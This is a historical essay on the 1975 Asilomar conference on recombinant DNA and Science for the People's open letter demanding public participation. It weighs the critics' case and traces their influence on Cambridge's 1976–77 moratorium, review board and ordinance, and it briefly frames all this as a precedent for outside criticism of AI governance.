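# Science for the People's 1975 open letter to the Asilomar conference, and its use as a precedent for criticising AI governance from outside

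## What was decided at Asilomar in 1975, and who were Science for the People?

About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference in Pacific Grove, California, on 24–27 February 1975 to decide how research on recombinant DNA should resume after a voluntary pause. On the third day they received an open letter from nine Boston-area members of Science for the People, a left-wing organisation that had grown out of the American movement against the Vietnam War. The nine, all scientists, argued that molecular biologists should not settle the matter alone. Many accounts praise the conference because scientists halted their own work before anyone made them. Yi (2025) notes in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that others fault it for treating risk as a technical matter and excluding people whom the technology might affect. People now disagree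 in the same way about artificial intelligence, whose developers write many of their own safety rules.

### Recombinant DNA and the Berg letter

To make recombinant DNA, a researcher joins genetic material from different organisms and usually copies the result inside a bacterium. The method depends on restriction enzymes, proteins that cut DNA at a particular sequence. One of them, EcoRI, leaves "sticky" ends, so any two pieces of DNA it has cut will attach to each other, whatever species they came from. A researcher can therefore splice a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside bacteria, and put the plasmid into *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), the standard laboratory bacterium. The gene multiplies with the bacteria. Biologists wanted the copies for study, but the idea of using the method commercially is just as old. Yi traces it to November 1969, when Peter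 Lobban, a graduate student at Stanford University, proposed using such cells to manufacture human hormones.

The first alarm was about a planned experiment that nobody carried out. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, was studying SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to join SV40 genes to a plasmid and copy them in *E. coli*. In June 1971 she described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Because SV40 made human cells in culture look like tumour cells and *E. coli* lives in the human gut, Pollack feared that bacteria carrying the virus's genes might spread cancer through the population.

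Berg at first found the objection outrageous, but after consulting colleagues he shelved the experiment that autumn. In an old interview included in *Science, Interrupted* (2025), from the Science History Institute's podcast Distillations, he said he would have taken the risk himself but doubted that he could accept it for the people working around him. Nobody knew how large the risk was. Several million people had already received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, with no sign of extra cancers. In January 1973, virologists reviewed the evidence at an earlier Asilomar meeting on tumour viruses and found no evidence that any known virus caused cancer in people.

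By then the technique was becoming easy. In June 1973, at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, described how he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had joined two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics. Two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, for time to discuss the hazards, and the chairs gave them about half an hour on the last morning. The participants still there voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee, and to publish the request. The Academy turned to Berg, who picked six colleagues for a one-day meeting at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974.

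That meeting led to the Berg letter of July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, in which Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. The first was constructing plasmids that might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second was joining DNA from tumour viruses, or other animal viruses, to DNA that copies itself. They wanted researchers to weigh carefully any plan to put animal DNA into bacteria, but did not ask them to stop. They conceded that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

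Eleven people signed the letter, four more than attended the MIT meeting. According to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Cohen had worried that a group without plasmid specialists would restrict his field and had threatened to publish his own letter, and Berg then invited him to sign. Fredrickson directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1975 to 1981 and was responsible for its rules on recombinant DNA, so he writes as a participant in the later dispute, though he cites archives.

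The pause that followed the letter became known as a "moratorium", although the letter never used the word. No one had the power to enforce the pause, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

### Who came

Berg and his co-signers had also called for an international meeting of "involved scientists", and the conference more or less fitted that description. Berg asked for suggestions but decided the final list of invitations himself. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues list three groups of invitees: people the session chairs had chosen, people doing or planning recombinant DNA research, and experts who could help assess its hazards. The organisers said they limited attendance to get a frank discussion.

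Counts of the participants differ slightly. Fredrickson gives about 90 Americans, 60 people from 12 other countries and 16 journalists; the organisers counted 155 participants in all, including 21 from the news media. Nearly everyone on Fredrickson's printed list of participants is a research biologist at a university, government laboratory or research institute. The list also includes six scientists from companies or company institutes, among them Merck, General Electric and G. D. Searle, as well as four lawyers and a handful of officials responsible for laboratory safety. No trade union, environmental organisation or residents' group appears on it. The journalists, from publications ranging from *Nature* to *Rolling Stone*, had to promise to file nothing until the meeting ended.

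The list was narrow even for a gathering of technical experts. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of intestinal disease, complained that hardly anyone present had experience handling dangerous germs. Philippe Kourilsky of the Pasteur Institute in Paris regretted the absence of ecologists. Both men were participants, and neither was asking for a public inquiry.

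### What they discussed, and what they left out

The agenda was laboratory safety, specifically which experiments researchers could do and with what precautions. Four of the five subject areas were biological, from the ecology of gut bacteria to the joining of animal virus DNA, and the fifth covered ethical and legal concerns. The programme in the National Academy of Sciences' *International Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) lists twenty minutes on the meeting's history and aims, followed immediately by methods for joining DNA. Research results took up much of the next three days.

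The lawyers spoke on the third evening. Alexander Capron, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told the scientists that they were making ethical judgments whenever they defined an acceptable risk, and that they were not competent to set the balance of risk and benefit for everyone else. Roger Dworkin of Indiana University then discussed negligence, workplace safety law and the prospect of multi-million-dollar lawsuits. Capron recalled fifty years later that Maxine Singer and her husband Daniel, the lawyer who had arranged the panel, had privately asked him to shake people up. The panel did so, but it did little to persuade the scientists to involve the public. By Fredrickson's account, they resolved to close ranks and show that they could finish the job themselves.

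Three large subjects stayed off the agenda, including biological weapons. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, recounts that David Baltimore, the MIT virologist who opened the conference, called recombinant DNA "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare" in his first remarks, but said the meeting was not designed to deal with that question. One working group had drafted a call for an international treaty against military use. The organisers kept it out of the final text, and Berg offered a vaguer line about a class of experiments that nobody should do with the containment then available. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist who had helped to persuade President Nixon to give up biological weapons, was not there, and Cobb found no trace of an invitation in the archives.

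The second omission was medical and commercial uses, and the third was the genetic alteration of human beings, which had been central to public argument about genetics at the start of the decade. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the German and American debates, describes how attention moved after the conference to escaped microbes, regulation and the autonomy of research.

Berg later defended the agenda as deliberate, saying that there was too little time and that it was premature to consider applications that were speculative and far off. This is a fair answer for human genetic alteration, which nobody in 1975 had the means to attempt, but a poor one for weapons. In a May 1975 letter from MIT, Baltimore told the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency that the potential for new agents of biological warfare was inherent in the technique.

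In November 1974, Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method. According to Distillations, Berg knew about the application before the conference and was furious, but almost no one else there had heard of it. Some of the people writing safety rules for the technique stood to gain from its use, and the others could not take that into account.

### The decision

The organisers spent Wednesday night writing a provisional statement and put it to the participants on Thursday morning, with a noon deadline. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, proposed a test sentence to the effect that the pause was over and work should go on with safeguards. It passed easily. Participants argued over the details until the lunch bell, when Berg called for a show of hands on the whole statement. Four or five people voted against it. Fredrickson names James Watson, Joshua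 Lederberg and Cohen; Waclaw Szybalski and Kourilsky said afterwards that they had opposed it too.

Watson wanted the moratorium lifted without the kind of restrictions proposed, Lederberg feared that recommendations would become law, and Cohen protested that he could not support wording he had not seen. The vote count is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears, because the participants had so little time. Anderson later explained that he voted in favour because he had not been able to consider all the issues and so could not reject the statement outright.

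The organisers then redrafted the text and published it in June as *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975). It said that most of the work should proceed under containment, meaning measures that keep the organisms in the laboratory. Containment could be physical, relying on equipment and procedure, or biological, relying on weakened bacteria and on vectors (plasmids or viruses) that cannot spread outside the laboratory. Brenner championed biological containment at the meeting. Precautions were to be set at one of four levels, according to the estimated risk.

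| Level | Kind of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Slight and well-understood hazards, such as joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New types of organism that seem unlikely to cause more disease or behave differently in the environment | No pipetting by mouth, entry for laboratory staff only, safety cabinets for work that throws up droplets |
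| Moderate | Organisms with a significant potential for disease or ecological disruption; also most work with DNA from warm-blooded animals | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, air pressure below that outside, weakened hosts and vectors |
| High | Organisms that could do severe harm | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested hosts and vectors |

A few experiments remained off limits for the time being: copying DNA from highly dangerous germs, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of any culture that could make a harmful product. Berg and colleagues described the risk categories as interim judgments, which later evidence might raise or lower.

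On 28 February, the day after the conference closed, an NIH committee adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The NIH guidelines, issued in June 1976, were fuller and set levels of physical containment from P1 to P4, the strictest. They were conditions of funding, so a company that paid for its own research did not have to follow them.

### Science for the People

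Science for the People began in 1969 among scientists who objected to the military uses of their work. That April its predecessor, Scientists and Engineers for Social and Political Action, led 250 physicists in a march to the White House against a planned anti-missile system. Over the next few years members picketed and interrupted meetings of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and police arrested several of them. Members argued over whether to serve the class struggle or act as critics within the profession, and most preferred to be critics.

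Members of Science for the People shared the view that science is not politically neutral. Because someone decides which research gets done and someone benefits from it, they did not see a scientific society's silence about Vietnam as neutral. *Dealing With Experts*, an article on recombinant DNA in the organisation's magazine, defines "elite science" as "knowledge in the service of powerful institutions".

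Jonathan Beckwith came to these ideas through his own laboratory research. In November 1969 his team at Harvard Medical School became the first to isolate a single gene, taking it from *E. coli*. He and his younger colleague James Shapiro called a press conference, where they warned that others might use such work for eugenics and declared that "the bad far outweighs the good". Shapiro announced that he was leaving science. Angry letters followed in *Science*, and a *New York Times* article remarked that the discoverers of fire must have had similar worries. Beckwith stayed in research. He later recalled finding out that two of his students belonged to Science for the People. He then became heavily involved himself and learned from other members how geneticists had taken part in the eugenics movement.

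The nine signers of the open letter were outside the conference, but they worked in the field as bacterial geneticists and molecular biologists. One of them, Ethan Signer of MIT, had taught Janet Mertz. Yi reports that Signer asked, in his course and in a paper that grew out of it, "who decides how and to whom gene manipulation is to be applied". Mertz had those discussions in mind when Pollack objected to her experiment, and she told Berg that she would not go on with it.

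Jonathan King, a molecular biologist at MIT, also signed. Ruth Hubbard, the first woman to gain tenure in biology at Harvard, belonged to the organisation. Later accounts often mention her alongside the people who wrote the letter, but she is not among its nine recorded signers.

Nobody from Science for the People went to Asilomar. Pollack gave up his place and suggested Beckwith, who received a late invitation but declined because he did not want to be the only person there who thought the work should stop altogether. It is unclear whether Berg invited King. King said it would have been "a set-up, to have one left guy" among 150 people. The group put its case in writing instead.

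## What did the open letter demand, and how strong was its case?

The nine signers made a procedural demand, that decisions about recombinant DNA "must not be made without public participation". They did not believe that molecular biologists were "capable of wisely regulating this development alone", and they wanted the moratorium to continue until several proposals for widening public input had taken effect. Fredrickson cites the copy in MIT's archives for these words. Another historian prints "cannot" instead of "must not", which softens the tone but does not change the demand.

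The letter's position was moderate for a radical group. The signers accepted that their own profession should have a part in the decisions but objected to its making them alone, and the pause they wanted to prolong covered only two types of experiment. Beckwith signed even though he thought the work should stop altogether.

The signers belonged to the Genetic Engineering Group of Science for the People. Fredrickson lists Fred Ausubel, Jon Beckwith and Luigi Gorini of Harvard; Kostia Bergman, Kaaren Janssen, Jonathan King, Ethan Signer and Annamaria Torriani of MIT; and Paolo Strigini of Boston University. The library catalogue entry for a copy of *Open Letter to the Asilomar Conference on Hazards of Recombinant DNA* from Maxine Singer's papers omits Signer. Neither list includes Ruth Hubbard.

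Participants received the letter on the third morning, along with several other communications. Scientific talks ran until lunch, and the conference never formally discussed the letter. Sydney Brenner, a member of the organising committee, later said that "most people just read and threw away" their copies. According to Cobb, Brenner was troubled by Science for the People's absence and noticed that the young scientists kept quiet while "pretty old people" did the talking. The participants also ignored a plea for support from Alexander Goldfarb, a molecular biologist who was trying to leave the Soviet Union.

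The organisers had invited Beckwith, who declined, so they did not shut the group out. But he was professionally much like everyone else on the list, and nobody attended as a technician, a cleaner or a neighbour of a laboratory.

The participants heard part of the signers' argument from the lawyers that evening. Daniel Singer told them that the public was paying for the research and would have to have its say, and Alexander Capron agreed that the public would have to be involved. But Capron used "the public" to mean government and the law. The signers' other work that year shows that they also wanted a say for people much closer to the laboratory work.

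### The plans behind the letter, and the papers that followed

In a 1985 issue of the organisation's magazine, Science for the People, Bergman described how the letter came about. In 1972 some Boston members had written a pamphlet for high-school science teachers about the possible misuse of genetics, including the cloning of mammals and genetic screening. After the Berg letter made headlines in the summer of 1974, members who worked on micro-organisms urged the others to take up the issue of recombinant DNA. Not all of them thought it important, but everyone at the first meeting that autumn wanted to widen the debate from containment to what people would eventually do with the technique and who had the right to control it.

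The group settled on three projects. Two were the appeal to the Asilomar conference and a talk at the annual meeting of the American Society for Microbiology. The third, which excited members most but was the least successful, was to organise the technicians, janitors and bottle-washers of MIT's biology department. The scientists who ran the laboratories confronted the organisers, who were several postdoctoral researchers and a professor, and made them feel that they might end up "out of the club". Members eventually surveyed safety practices, but according to Bergman, the technician due to present the results was stopped from travelling to the meeting.

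Bergman was recalling events ten years old in which he had taken part. His account of the group's interest in laboratory staff nevertheless fits what it wrote at the time. After the microbiologists' meeting in 1975, Science for the People sent its paper to the NIH committee that was drafting the guidelines, with a covering letter from Allen Silverstone of MIT's Cancer Research Center. Silverstone complained that the committee had brushed many criticisms aside, and asked for ways to assign responsibility and enforce the rules. He had two in mind:

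- Researchers would have to file a public "biohazard impact statement" before receiving NIH money. It would cover possible effects on the health of workers and on the surrounding environment.
- Each institution would have a safety committee that included technicians, students, clerical workers and custodians as well as senior scientists. The committee would have guaranteed authority to restrict hazardous work.

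Both ideas were realistic. Since 1966 NIH had required a local board to approve clinical experiments at any institution it funded, and it soon required each board to include at least one member from outside, as Fredrickson notes. Silverstone was asking for something similar to protect laboratory workers.

The group took a harsher line in Science for the People's *Gene Implantation* (March 1976). It asked why, if the experiments were on trial, the experimenters should act as "prosecutor, judge, and jury." It called the moratorium misleading because the measure appeared to serve the public's welfare, although nobody had informed or consulted the public. It also objected that private industry, which the NIH rules did not bind, stood to profit most and would grow the bacteria on a much larger scale.

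The article is less careful than the letter to NIH. It wrongly says that the Berg letter asked for all recombinant DNA research to stop. It also warns that gut bacteria carrying a working insulin gene would quickly kill their host, but the gut digests insulin and absorbs almost none of it, which is why people with diabetes inject it.

### Why the organisers kept the agenda narrow

Berg and colleagues wrote that the conference was meant to review progress in the research and discuss how to deal with its potential biohazards. On the first morning, Baltimore told the participants that hazards mattered more for their purposes than benefits or molecular biology itself. He added that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

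Even with that limited aim, the participants nearly failed. Fredrickson describes virologists, plasmid specialists, bacterial virus researchers and cell biologists who hardly knew one another's methods and suspected that strangers would restrict their field. The plasmid working group produced more detail than the meeting could absorb. The animal virus group arrived without a draft and wrote two pages, devoting the second to a dissent by one member, Andrew Lewis, who wanted to wait for safer vectors. On the last morning someone shouted that his working group's statement had "been prostituted".

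So the organisers had reason to fear that a broader subject would have left them with no agreement. A fiftieth-anniversary gathering in 2025 lends that fear some support. Its organisers deliberately brought together a wide range of people, and according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, the participants' interests were too varied for one focused discussion like that of 1975. But the comparison is loose, because the 2025 group was not under pressure, as the 1975 group was, to lift a moratorium by noon on Thursday.

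This defence addresses the agenda, but much of Science for the People's objection was to who took part. The organisers could have kept the subject narrow and still invited a wider mix of people to discuss it.

### Conflict of interest and consent

The "prosecutor, judge, and jury" charge is about conflict of interest. The people setting the conditions for the research wanted to do it, and their careers depended on it. Critics whose statement appears in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977) made the same point. They wrote that they did not think Baltimore and his colleagues malevolent, but that "we can hardly trust ourselves to be altruistic" about our own work.

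The conference did not produce the lax rules that would be expected if self-interest had settled everything. One working group put "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers splice in fragments from an animal's whole genome, in its highest hazard class. This dismayed colleagues who would have needed scarce high-containment laboratories. According to Fredrickson, nobody substantially relaxed the Asilomar agreements until the end of 1978. Still, every biologist who hoped to use the technique had an interest in resuming the research, even under tiresome precautions. The charge of self-interest is therefore stronger against the decision to end the pause than against the precautions. A few disinterested members on the organising committee would have partly addressed that charge without adding anything to the agenda.

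In its argument from consent, Science for the People wrote that technicians faced the greatest risk and had no part in the decision, and that the public faced some risk too. As evidence that containment fails, the group cited 423 infections and three deaths over 25 years at the US Army's biological laboratories at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Those figures show that germs do infect people in specially equipped laboratories, but they are a poor guide to the danger from weakened *E. coli* because the Army was working with organisms already known to cause disease.

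The biologists' own discussions best illustrate the problem. At the January 1973 Asilomar meeting on tumour viruses, Francis Black of Yale said that if five or ten people lost their lives, it might be "a small price" for the lives that cancer research could save. James Watson replied that the dead could easily be people "in no sense connected with the experimental work", and would certainly not be those who became famous for finding the cause of cancer.

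The signers asked for participation, which is easy to arrange for laboratory staff. They did not ask for the individual consent of a whole city, which nobody can obtain. The containment rules protected technicians whether or not anyone had consulted them, but a technician who can avoid a risk only by quitting has not agreed to it. The need for a narrow agenda does not justify leaving technicians out, because they knew whether people really stop pipetting by mouth when they are in a hurry, which is a question about containment.

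### Missing expertise

Science for the People complained that nobody had consulted experts in epidemiology, public health, occupational safety or microbial ecology. This was overstated, because the participants included Stanley Falkow, who had medical training and knew a great deal about bacteria, and Anderson, who had experience of epidemics. But such expertise was scarce. When Anderson asked members of the plasmid working group to raise their hands if they had experience handling germs that cause epidemics, they admitted, rather sheepishly, that they had probably all had too little.

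But Anderson's complaint did not help the case for a longer moratorium, because he thought the inexperience had made his colleagues too fearful. In an interview a few months later he described them as "a bunch of innocents abroad", worrying about hazards that nobody had shown to exist. He and another British scientist, William Smith, had presented evidence at the conference that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. The critics assumed that outside experts would call for more caution, but some experts would have called for less on this question.

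The narrow agenda strengthens the critics' argument about who was left out, because a meeting confined to biohazards needed people who knew about infection more than it needed another day of research results.

### Biological weapons

Documents from the time give little evidence that Science for the People criticised the conference for omitting biological weapons, a failing that later critics often cite. The passages Fredrickson quotes from the open letter don't mention weapons, and neither does Silverstone's letter to NIH. In March 1976 the group referred in passing to "novel biological bombs", as an example of the horror stories that one could easily invent. Bergman did list "military use" among the social issues that members had wanted the public to debate, but he was looking back in 1985.

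The clear warning about military use in February 1975 came from inside the conference. The plasmid working group, which drafted the call for a treaty, wrote that military applications had "perhaps the greatest potential for biohazards". Its chairman, the microbiologist Richard Novick, campaigned against biological weapons, and by 1985 he was on the editorial advisory board of Science for the People's magazine. His politics overlapped with the signers', but he was speaking as an invited expert.

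When someone asked on the last morning why the organisers had left the passage out, Baltimore called it a conscious decision. He had found a "demonstrable split in opinion", and several participants had told him at length that the matter was a philosophical one about the right of free inquiry. Cobb takes this exchange from the historian Susan Wright's work on the conference tapes. It is the most direct evidence that the organisers dropped a subject because it threatened agreement, even though the working group had described that subject as possibly the greatest hazard of all.

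The practical harm is hard to establish. The Biological Weapons Convention, a 1972 treaty, came into force a month after the conference, and an official at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told Baltimore that it already covered new kinds of weapon. In 1980 the treaty's members confirmed that it applied to recombinant DNA. The Soviet Union had begun a secret weapons programme using the technique before the conference met, and a government prepared to break a treaty is unlikely to have stopped because of a resolution by biologists.

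A public warning could have put the subject before other scientists and legislators a year sooner. In April 1976 the Federation of American Scientists warned that someone could put genes from dangerous germs into organisms able to spread rapidly, and noted that treaties are neither universal nor self-enforcing.

### Whether to use the technique at all

Beckwith objected to the ends that recombinant DNA would serve rather than to how well it was contained, and he applied this objection to his own laboratory. In a March 1977 talk at a National Academy of Sciences forum, published in *Recombinant DNA* (Beckwith 1977), he said that he and his colleagues had discussed how the technique would make some of their experiments much easier, and had decided not to use it. He did not think those experiments endangered anyone's health, but he did not want to contribute to a technology that he expected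 to do profound harm to society.

He began with recent examples. Schools were giving amphetamines to about a million American children a year to control behaviour that, he believed, was in most cases caused by crowded classrooms rather than illness. General Motors required women of child-bearing age to be sterilised if they wanted to work around lead oxide, instead of cleaning up the plants. In each case people in authority treated a social problem as a defect in the individual, and he predicted that they would use recombinant DNA in the same way, as a "genetic fix". Unlike a drug, which parents could make a school stop giving, an inserted gene could not be taken out again. He concluded that technologies should be developed "only after social decisions that they are wanted and needed".

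The argument is weakest where it moves from the examples to the technique. The schools and General Motors had acted without recombinant DNA, so a laboratory's refusal to use it would not have stopped them. Beckwith also gave little weight to patients who might benefit, though he did not oppose all genetic treatment of people. The group had made a similar mistake in its March 1976 article, where it argued that the benefits would be worth as much in 25 years as in 20, overlooking people who would die in the meantime.

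Beckwith had a good reply to Berg's view that human applications were too remote to discuss in 1975. When Beckwith's team isolated a bacterial gene in 1969, most scientists had said that purifying human genes was impossible or decades away. By his count, it took four years. According to Beckwith, Baltimore conceded at the same forum that supporters of the research had exaggerated its benefits because they felt they had to justify it to the public. This undermined the organisers' reason for not discussing distant harms, since distant benefits were already being used to argue for the work.

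The signers wanted the pause to last until others could take part. They had not asked the conference to settle the proper ends of genetics, which nobody could have done in three and a half days. But they were asking for an open-ended extension of a voluntary pause, and Watson, who had helped call for it, already wanted it to end. Bergman thought the outcome trapped the critics too. Once the conference offered biological containment as a solution, the urgent question was always whether a particular precaution was good enough, and even members of the group found it hard to talk about anything else. In Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), the Boston chapter opened with the danger to the health of local communities.

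### Krimsky's alternatives

Sheldon Krimsky's 1982 history, *Genetic Alchemy*, gives the fullest assessment of the conference as a way of making policy. Fredrickson summarises Krimsky's criticisms under five headings: how the organisers selected participants, how clear the decision-making was, which subjects they allowed, how far the public took part, and how they controlled dissent. Krimsky was sympathetic to the critics and helped to produce the 1985 issue in which Bergman's article appeared, but his criticisms do not depend on their politics, and several participants had complained of the same things.

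He also said the organisers could have asked health organisations to nominate specialists in infectious disease, immunology and medical microbiology. They could have invited papers openly, sought expertise from environmental organisations, and included groups concerned with occupational health. These changes would have suited a meeting about biohazards without requiring a debate on eugenics or capitalism.

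Krimsky admitted that opening up the process in this way risked losing control of the issues. Newcomers might not have kept to the programme, and an occupational health organisation might well have asked who would inspect the laboratories or why industry was exempt. The organisers could reasonably fear that such questions would prevent the agreement they needed by Thursday. But the signers saw the organisers' control of the issues as the problem. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, sees the conference's legacy in its approach to scientific self-regulation rather than in any particular rule. If he is right, the choice of participants mattered for much longer than the containment levels they agreed on.

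## What did the critics change after Asilomar?

The critics turned next to the NIH committee that was writing permanent rules, and got little from it. Most of the committee's members already used recombinant DNA or planned to. In August 1975 one of its drafts reached a Cold Spring Harbor meeting of researchers who study bacterial viruses. Members of the group joined other biologists in attacking it as a retreat from earlier, stricter positions. Bob Park and Scott Thacher of the Boston chapter described the episode in the magazine Science for the People in 1977, but did not claim that the protest changed the text. Scheffler (2025) notes in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a history of the dispute around Boston, that the finished guidelines dealt with risk inside the laboratory and gave nearby towns no role.

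In the spring of 1976 the MIT chapter surveyed 150 technicians, graduate students and other laboratory workers. According to Scheffler, the survey drew attention to a lack of clean places to eat and occupational health services, poor training, and the need for someone to enforce safety rules. These complaints applied whether or not recombinant DNA was dangerous.

At the University of Michigan that spring, faculty member Susan Wright and local members of Science for the People raised enough concern to prompt a two-day public forum, which drew more than 600 people. The faculty committees then approved the research almost unanimously, subject to the NIH rules. Publicity had given outsiders a hearing but no power over the decision. In Cambridge, the critics found a city council that could block the research.

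### Harvard's P3 laboratory

In early 1976 Harvard was planning a laboratory at P3, the second-strictest level of containment. On 19 February it placed a notice in the classified pages of the *Cambridge Chronicle* announcing a public meeting about a grant to "renovate" part of its Biological Laboratories for research on "animal cells, tumors, viruses, and plasmids". The notice did not mention recombinant DNA, and few people came to the meeting.

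Several of Harvard's own biologists objected to the laboratory. Carroll Williams said he would move his offices if the university built it. Ruth Hubbard asked whether visitors to the building might become infected. In March 1977 she told a National Academy of Sciences forum about a larger worry, that blurring the boundaries between species would have effects nobody could foresee or reverse. Her husband, the Nobel laureate George Wald, wanted the laboratory in a thinly populated area. He said the existing building was fifty years old and full of ants that he thought nobody could get rid of. Hubbard took part in the controversy as a dissenter inside Harvard, a year after the open letter.

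Scientists who shared these worries invited a city councillor, Barbara Ackermann, to watch a Harvard committee review the plan. The night before, she had seen *The Andromeda Strain*, a film about a lethal microbe from space, according to Distillations' *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025). On 8 June the *Boston Phoenix*, an alternative weekly, ran a cover story called "Biohazards at Harvard". Daniel Branton, who chaired Harvard's biohazards committee, tried in the story to play down the danger to Cambridge in particular by saying that if an organism escaped, "we might as well be talking about the world".

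### The hearings and the moratorium

Mayor Alfred Vellucci had quarrelled with Harvard for years and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard to ease the parking shortage. His voters in East Cambridge lived close to factories, and he suspected that his father had died of a disease caught at work there. He called hearings for 23 June and 7 July. NIH issued its guidelines on the day of the first hearing, and Maxine Singer brought them to it.

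Jonathan King told the council that his MIT laboratory poured salmonella down the drain without decontaminating it, and that "in our labs, people get sick". He compared the NIH guidelines to tobacco safety rules written by the tobacco industry. David Clem, a councillor, had concluded that he could not judge the scientific risk, so he examined how the rules had been made. He asked Singer whether she believed in civilian control of the military, and explained that people with an interest in an activity should not regulate it. This was the open letter's argument, now made by an elected official who had a vote.

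Accounts disagree about what the council did next. Vellucci wanted to stop all recombinant DNA experiments in the city for at least two years. Mark Ptashne, a Harvard molecular biologist, replied that nearly every experiment in his department would have to end. The council instead voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on work at containment levels P3 and P4, as Science for the People reported that autumn. Scheffler says the moratorium covered all recombinant DNA work, as does Chira in *Red Tape and DNA*, an article in Harvard's student newspaper, the *Crimson*. Science for the People's report is better evidence because the group wrote it at the time and complained in it that less strictly contained experiments at Harvard and MIT were carrying on as before.

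The moratorium lasted seven months. In late September the council unanimously extended it by three months, which university scientists had already agreed to, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends DNA Experiment Ban; Wald, Meselson Debate Gene Research*. In January the council added 30 days, after Vellucci had asked for 90. The ban ended when the council passed an ordinance on 7 February 1977. Some accounts give six months because they omit the January extension, or three because they count only the original vote.

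In practice, it mostly affected MIT, which had P3 laboratories ready to use. *DNA, Eventually* reports that an associate dean told Dalton that Harvard's would not be finished until May or June 1977.

### How the review board worked

The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. In a letter of 6 August, Sullivan (1976) told the councillors which kinds of panel he had rejected. If he mixed supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, the two sides would spend their time trying to sway the neutral members. He ruled out a panel of biologists because the issue had reached the city through a dispute among biologists, and he doubted that he could find knowledgeable ones who had not already made up their minds. He chose nine residents instead:

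- Francis Comunale, the city's health commissioner, as chair
- Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor
- a structural engineer
- a doctor certified in infectious diseases
- a public health nurse who was also a social worker
- a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board of directors
- a former councillor
- a member of a neighbourhood citizens' committee
- Sheldon Krimsky, the controversy's later historian, who then worked on urban and environmental policy at Tufts University

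Comunale soon gave up his vote because the board was to advise him, which was a possible conflict of interest. Hayes took over as chair of the eight remaining members, though some later accounts give the number as seven.

Sullivan gave them the narrow question of whether P3-level research might harm public health in Cambridge. They were to review the NIH guidelines, containment methods, compliance checks and plans for accidents such as fires. They could hire consultants with his approval, request laboratory designs and reports from the universities' biohazard committees, and answer residents' questions.

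The board met twice a week for more than four months, partly in public and partly in private. It heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. The witnesses included NIH officials, laboratory technicians and members of Science for the People. Members of the board worked like a jury and wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt". No research could literally pass that test, so they settled for adding precautions.

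Krimsky explained their reasoning in the group's magazine. Many of the assurances they heard rested on analogy, evolutionary theory or extrapolation from limited data, and some members doubted that results obtained under ideal conditions would hold in a working laboratory. They also worried about organisms that might cause illness only after a long delay, a risk the NIH guidelines largely ignored.

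The board finished its report on 21 December 1976, and the council received it on 5 January. The board agreed unanimously that P3 research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines with extra conditions. The most important condition required every P3 experiment to use bacteria and vectors of at least grade EK2, which were weakened so that they would rarely survive outside the laboratory. Hayes told Dalton that the board expected some P4 experiments to be moved down to P3 and wanted a second barrier in place. Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, had only the reservation that this combination would be safe enough for P4 experiments. He and Wald both praised the board's work, though they disagreed about almost everything else in the dispute.

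The members also wanted the federal government to apply the guidelines to industry, keep a national register of people working with recombinant DNA, and pay for monitoring their health. They wrote that decisions about risk and benefit "must not be adjudicated within the inner circles of the scientific establishment".

### The ordinance

The council adopted the board's proposals by nine votes to none, after rejecting Vellucci's motion for a complete ban. Science for the People reported a 6–5 vote on a similar proposal, but that count is impossible because the council had only nine members. Vellucci voted for the ordinance but filed an affidavit recording his opposition to it. Ackermann thought a ban would be useless. She told Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*, that if scientists could not do the work in their laboratories, "they'll do it in their basements in Belmont", a nearby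 suburb.

The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) went well beyond the NIH guidelines. It applied to everyone in the city, whoever paid for the research. The table compares its terms with what members of Science for the People had asked for since 1975.

| What the group wanted | What the ordinance provided |
|---|---|
| Technicians, students, clerical workers and custodians on each institution's safety committee | Representation for technicians, and at least one outside member approved by the city |
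| A public statement of hazards before a project received NIH money | Review of every proposal by a new Cambridge Biohazards Committee |
| Better training and real enforcement | Compulsory training, site visits, fines of $200 a day and a power to close laboratories |
| Rules that bind private companies | Rules for all recombinant DNA work in Cambridge |
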